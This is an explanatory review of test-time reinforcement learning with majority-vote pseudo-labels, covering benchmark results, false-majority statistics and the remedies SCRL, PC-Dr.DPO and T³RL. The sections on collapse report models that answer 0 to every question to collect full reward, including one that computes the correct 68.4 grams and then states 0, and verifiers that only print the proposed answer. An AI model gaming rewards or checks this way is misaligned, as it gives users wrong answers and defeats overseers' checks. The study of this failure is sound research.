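Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

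| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On every benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy after training was higher than the original model's majority-vote accuracy. On MATH-500, TTRL performed nearly as well as training on the true answers.

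Some of the gain probably has little to do with better reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, it should have done much better on the easy ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words) before TTRL and 624 after, with a limit of 3,072. The model may largely have learned to finish its solutions and state the answer in the expected form.

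In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested TTRL on a version of this model that already followed instructions well. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.2% to 77.9%, while the base model's accuracy had risen from 32.7% to 73.0% in Zuo and colleagues' test.

The gain also shrank as the questions got harder, from 45 percentage points on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 17 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the harder questions.

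### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.3 is scattered over many other answers. In $N$ independent samples, the wrong answer leads the right one by $0.1N$ votes on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.69N}$. Counting ties as half, the probability that it wins is about

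$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1N}{\sqrt{0.69N}}\right)\approx\Phi\bigl(0.12\sqrt N\bigr)$$

When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority label more predictable and less likely to be right. In one example, the chance that the label is wrong is 68% with 16 samples, 83% with 64 and 97% with 256.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training a language model by rewarding agreement with its majority answer drives the probability of its most likely answer to 1, and notes that this happens even if that answer is wrong.

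Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in the vote. The population majority is the answer that would win with unlimited samples. A pseudo label can be wrong because the population majority is wrong, or because a limited sample happened to pick a different answer. For questions with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that one sample is right and $m$ the number of samples. The chance that the sampled majority differs from the population majority is at most

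$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

More samples remove sampling error, but they can't correct a false population majority. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Garg and colleagues' impossibility result leads to the same conclusion for classifiers.

A false majority is stable if the same wrong answer would win almost every new round of sampling, and unstable if another answer would often win. With 64 samples per round, a false majority is somewhat unstable if the wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3. It is stable if those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, because the wrong answer then wins more than 99.9% of the time.

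### Are most of the rewards still right?

Zuo and colleagues explain why TTRL can work even when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were right. A wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit". These hits were common because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its output.

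This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because when the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, no matter how many of the zero rewards are correct. The incorrect rewards go to solutions that match the label and to solutions with the right answer, which together make up 70% of the solutions in the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. *From the Inside Out* argues that what Zuo and colleagues call lucky hits are a major reason TTRL converges early and gains less than it could.

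A simpler possible explanation for the improvement on AIME is that the model learned to give its majority answer every time. At the start, the majority answer was right for 37% of questions, while a single answer was right 12.9% of the time. Always giving the majority answer would therefore raise accuracy to about 37%, not far below the 40.2% that TTRL reached.

### Harder questions and rising vote shares

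In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the share of questions where the majority answer was wrong rose sharply with difficulty on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. Training results fit this pattern. *From the Inside Out* trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmarks, once with majority labels and once with the true answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

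| Benchmark | Before training | Majority labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| AMC | 33.1 | 52.3 | 82.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5 | 22.1 | 62.7 |

The gap between the two kinds of label grows from 10 points on MATH-500 to 41 on AIME. Some of this gap may come from memorisation, since the model was trained on the true answers to the test questions.

On AIME, the vote share rose much faster when the model was trained on majority labels than when it was trained on true labels. With majority labels, the vote share soon reached its maximum, and accuracy levelled off at about the same time, around step 125. A rising vote share is therefore no better a sign of progress than rising coverage is for an image classifier.

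*From the Inside Out* tries to slow this down by giving less weight to questions on which the model produces very few distinct answers. This penalty and a vote that takes confidence into account together raised accuracy on AIME from 22.1% to 23.5%. The penalty can't target false majorities specifically, because it also applies when the model agrees on the right answer.

### Full reward for answering 0

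A model rewarded for matching its own majority answer can get the full reward without solving anything if it gives the same answer to every question. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority rewards. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

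By step 846, the model was answering 0 regardless of the problem. One problem was to find how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. Its other solutions to the problem also ended in 0, so every solution got the full reward.

This is collapse in the strict sense, the language-model version of a classifier that puts every image in one class. Other studies have found it too:

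- *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes models that, after long training, wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed.
- In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model that answered ten-option questions with a single letter mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A sufficiently large bonus for varied answers prevented this, but in some tests a bonus that prevented collapse was too small to reverse it.
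- In Wang and colleagues' tests, TTRL cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten-option mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%. Always choosing the same letter would score about 10%.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues helps explain the damage. They trained models with fixed labels, but replaced some of the true answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once half the labels were wrong.

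False majority answers alone don't always ruin training. If the labels are fixed, a model gets almost no reward for answering 0 to everything. But a model trained on its own majority answers can change the labels by changing its answers, so it can get rewarded for always answering 0. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, rewarding majority answers improved only the mathematics-specialised models.

### Abstaining when the vote is weak

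The most direct remedy is to restore the threshold. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SCRL, a method that accepts a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, no answer gets a positive label.

Weak majorities are especially harmful because of how the usual training algorithm, GRPO, scales rewards. It subtracts the question's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a share $f$ of the solutions matches the label, each of them gets a weight of

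$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each solution that gives the majority answer has a weight of 0.33 when 90% of the solutions agree and 3 when only 10% do. It therefore gets nine times the weight when the majority is weak, the opposite of what a confidence filter would do.

SCRL can filter out many unstable false majorities but not stable ones. In the example where the wrong answer has a probability of 0.4 and the right one 0.3, the wrong answer's expected lead is 10 points, so SCRL should usually abstain. With 64 samples, a normal approximation suggests that SCRL accepts the wrong answer about 37% of the time and the right one about 1%, while TTRL would accept the wrong answer 83% of the time. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, however, SCRL accepts the wrong answer in more than 99% of votes.

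The next table compares SCRL with TTRL, using 32 samples per vote. Minerva contains physics-based mathematics problems.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 1.9 | 23.2 | 50.0 | 21.4 |
| With TTRL | 2.6 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 31.6 |
| With SCRL | 8.4 | 41.5 | 68.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before training | 4.6 | 34.0 | 46.5 | 10.1 |
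| With TTRL | 16.8 | 65.7 | 85.7 | 14.5 |
| With SCRL | 26.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 |

The largest difference is on Minerva with the 7B model, where TTRL peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated. With the 3B model, SCRL did worse than TTRL on the same benchmark. Yan and colleagues think SCRL abstained too often. The small model had little physics knowledge, and correct answers written in different forms or with different rounding split the vote.

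### Learning from unlikely answers

A majority vote reduces dozens of answers to a single label and discards the rest of their distribution, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. SCRL uses some of the discarded information by penalising answers that are probably wrong. An answer becomes a negative label if it meets two conditions:

- It has less than 12.5% of the votes.
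- The model was at least as uncertain as its average for the question while writing the solutions that led to it, as measured by the entropy of its word choices.

The entropy condition is meant to protect correct answers that are still rare. Before training, correct solutions to AIME 2024 questions had an average entropy of 0.208, compared with 0.288 for incorrect ones.

Negative labels were almost always right in a test on AMC, and they seem to matter more than abstention. Without them, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 8.4% to 1.2% on AIME 2025 and from 41.5% to 37.7% on AMC. Without abstention, accuracy fell to 3.9% on AIME 2025, but that 4.5-point drop amounts to little more than one question because the test has only 30. On AMC, accuracy without abstention rose slightly, to 41.8%.

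Correct negative labels can still strengthen a false majority. In the same example, the leading wrong answer has too many votes to receive a negative label, so the negative labels apply only to the scattered wrong answers. Suppose training eliminates all the scattered answers and their probability goes to the other two in proportion to their current shares. The leading wrong answer rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and the right one from 0.30 to 0.43. The lead grows from 10 points to 14, enough for SCRL to accept the wrong answer as a positive label.

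### Weighting by stability

Wang and colleagues keep every majority label but make smaller updates when the vote looks unstable. They use the vote share to estimate how likely a new round of sampling is to produce the same majority label, without repeating the vote.

Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on pairs of solutions, one that matches the label and one that doesn't. Let $\nu$ be the probability that the current model assigns to the preferred order of a pair. Each pair's weight is proportional to

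$$\nu^{1/\beta},\qquad \beta=\beta_{\text{base}}\times\text{vote share}$$

A low vote share gives more weight to pairs that the model already orders as the label requires, and those pairs change the model less. For two pairs with $\nu=0.8$ and $\nu=0.4$, and with $\beta_{\text{base}}=1$, the weights are about 0.67 and 0.33 when the vote share is close to 1. At a vote share of 0.5 they are 0.80 and 0.20, which lowers an upper bound on the size of the update by about 16%.

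Using vote share to decide how much to trust a label addresses only unstable majorities. A wrong answer with 60% of the votes still gets more trust than a right one with 40%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that vote share doesn't show whether a label is correct.

The method also stores the solutions to a question when they all agree. If a later vote gives a different answer, the model trains on the stored solutions instead. This helps prevent forgetting, and removing it lowered one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. But if the unanimous answer was wrong, training on the stored solutions could bring the model back to the mistake.

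In tests with five models and six benchmarks, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three alternatives in 24 of 30 cases, though two of the matches were cases where every method collapsed. TTRL collapsed in three cases overall, and a method that directly minimises entropy collapsed in 11. Replacing the vote-dependent $\beta$ with a constant lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500, so the weighting seems to help.

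### Checking answers with tools

A calculation outside the model can expose a stable false majority. Liao and colleagues add such a check to TTRL in a method called T³RL:

1. A second language model, the verifier, reads the question and a proposed solution and writes a short Python program to calculate the answer.
2. An interpreter runs the program.
3. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes, five instead of one in the best setting.
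4. The answer with the most weighted votes becomes the pseudo label.

In the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, 64 samples give the wrong answer about 26 votes and the right one 19. If the check passes 60% of the right solutions and 20% of the wrong ones, the weighted totals are about 65 for the right answer and 46 for the wrong one, so the label becomes correct. If the check passed 60% of both, the wrong answer would still win, by 87 to 65. The check therefore has to fail on different questions from the model, just as a second view of an image must.

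T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. With only 16 checked answers per question, T³RL reached 20.0% on AIME, still better than TTRL with 64 unchecked ones, and used about 60% fewer tokens in training.

Running code accounted for part of the gain on AIME. A verifier that judged solutions without running code reached 18.3%. When the model checked its own solutions with code, it reached 16.7%, only slightly better than TTRL.

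However, verification changed only 12.9% of the labels on MATH-500, 10.8% on AMC and 5.4% on AIME, the benchmark with the most wrong majority answers. If more than half of the majority answers on AIME were wrong, as they were for Zuo and colleagues' larger model at the start of training, verification must have left most of the wrong ones unchanged.

The verifier was only about 73% accurate on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Counting only verified solutions worked less well than giving them extra votes. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters lowered the average accuracy of a model of the same size from 15.7% with TTRL to 14.3%. It often wrote programs that just printed the proposed answer, so the check confirmed the answer whether or not it was correct.

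The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. TTRL lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while Liao and colleagues' method raised it to 78.5%. The verifier translated each puzzle into formal logic, and a solver checked whether the proposed solution was consistent with every statement. The solver's check is exact, but its result depends on the verifier translating the puzzle correctly.
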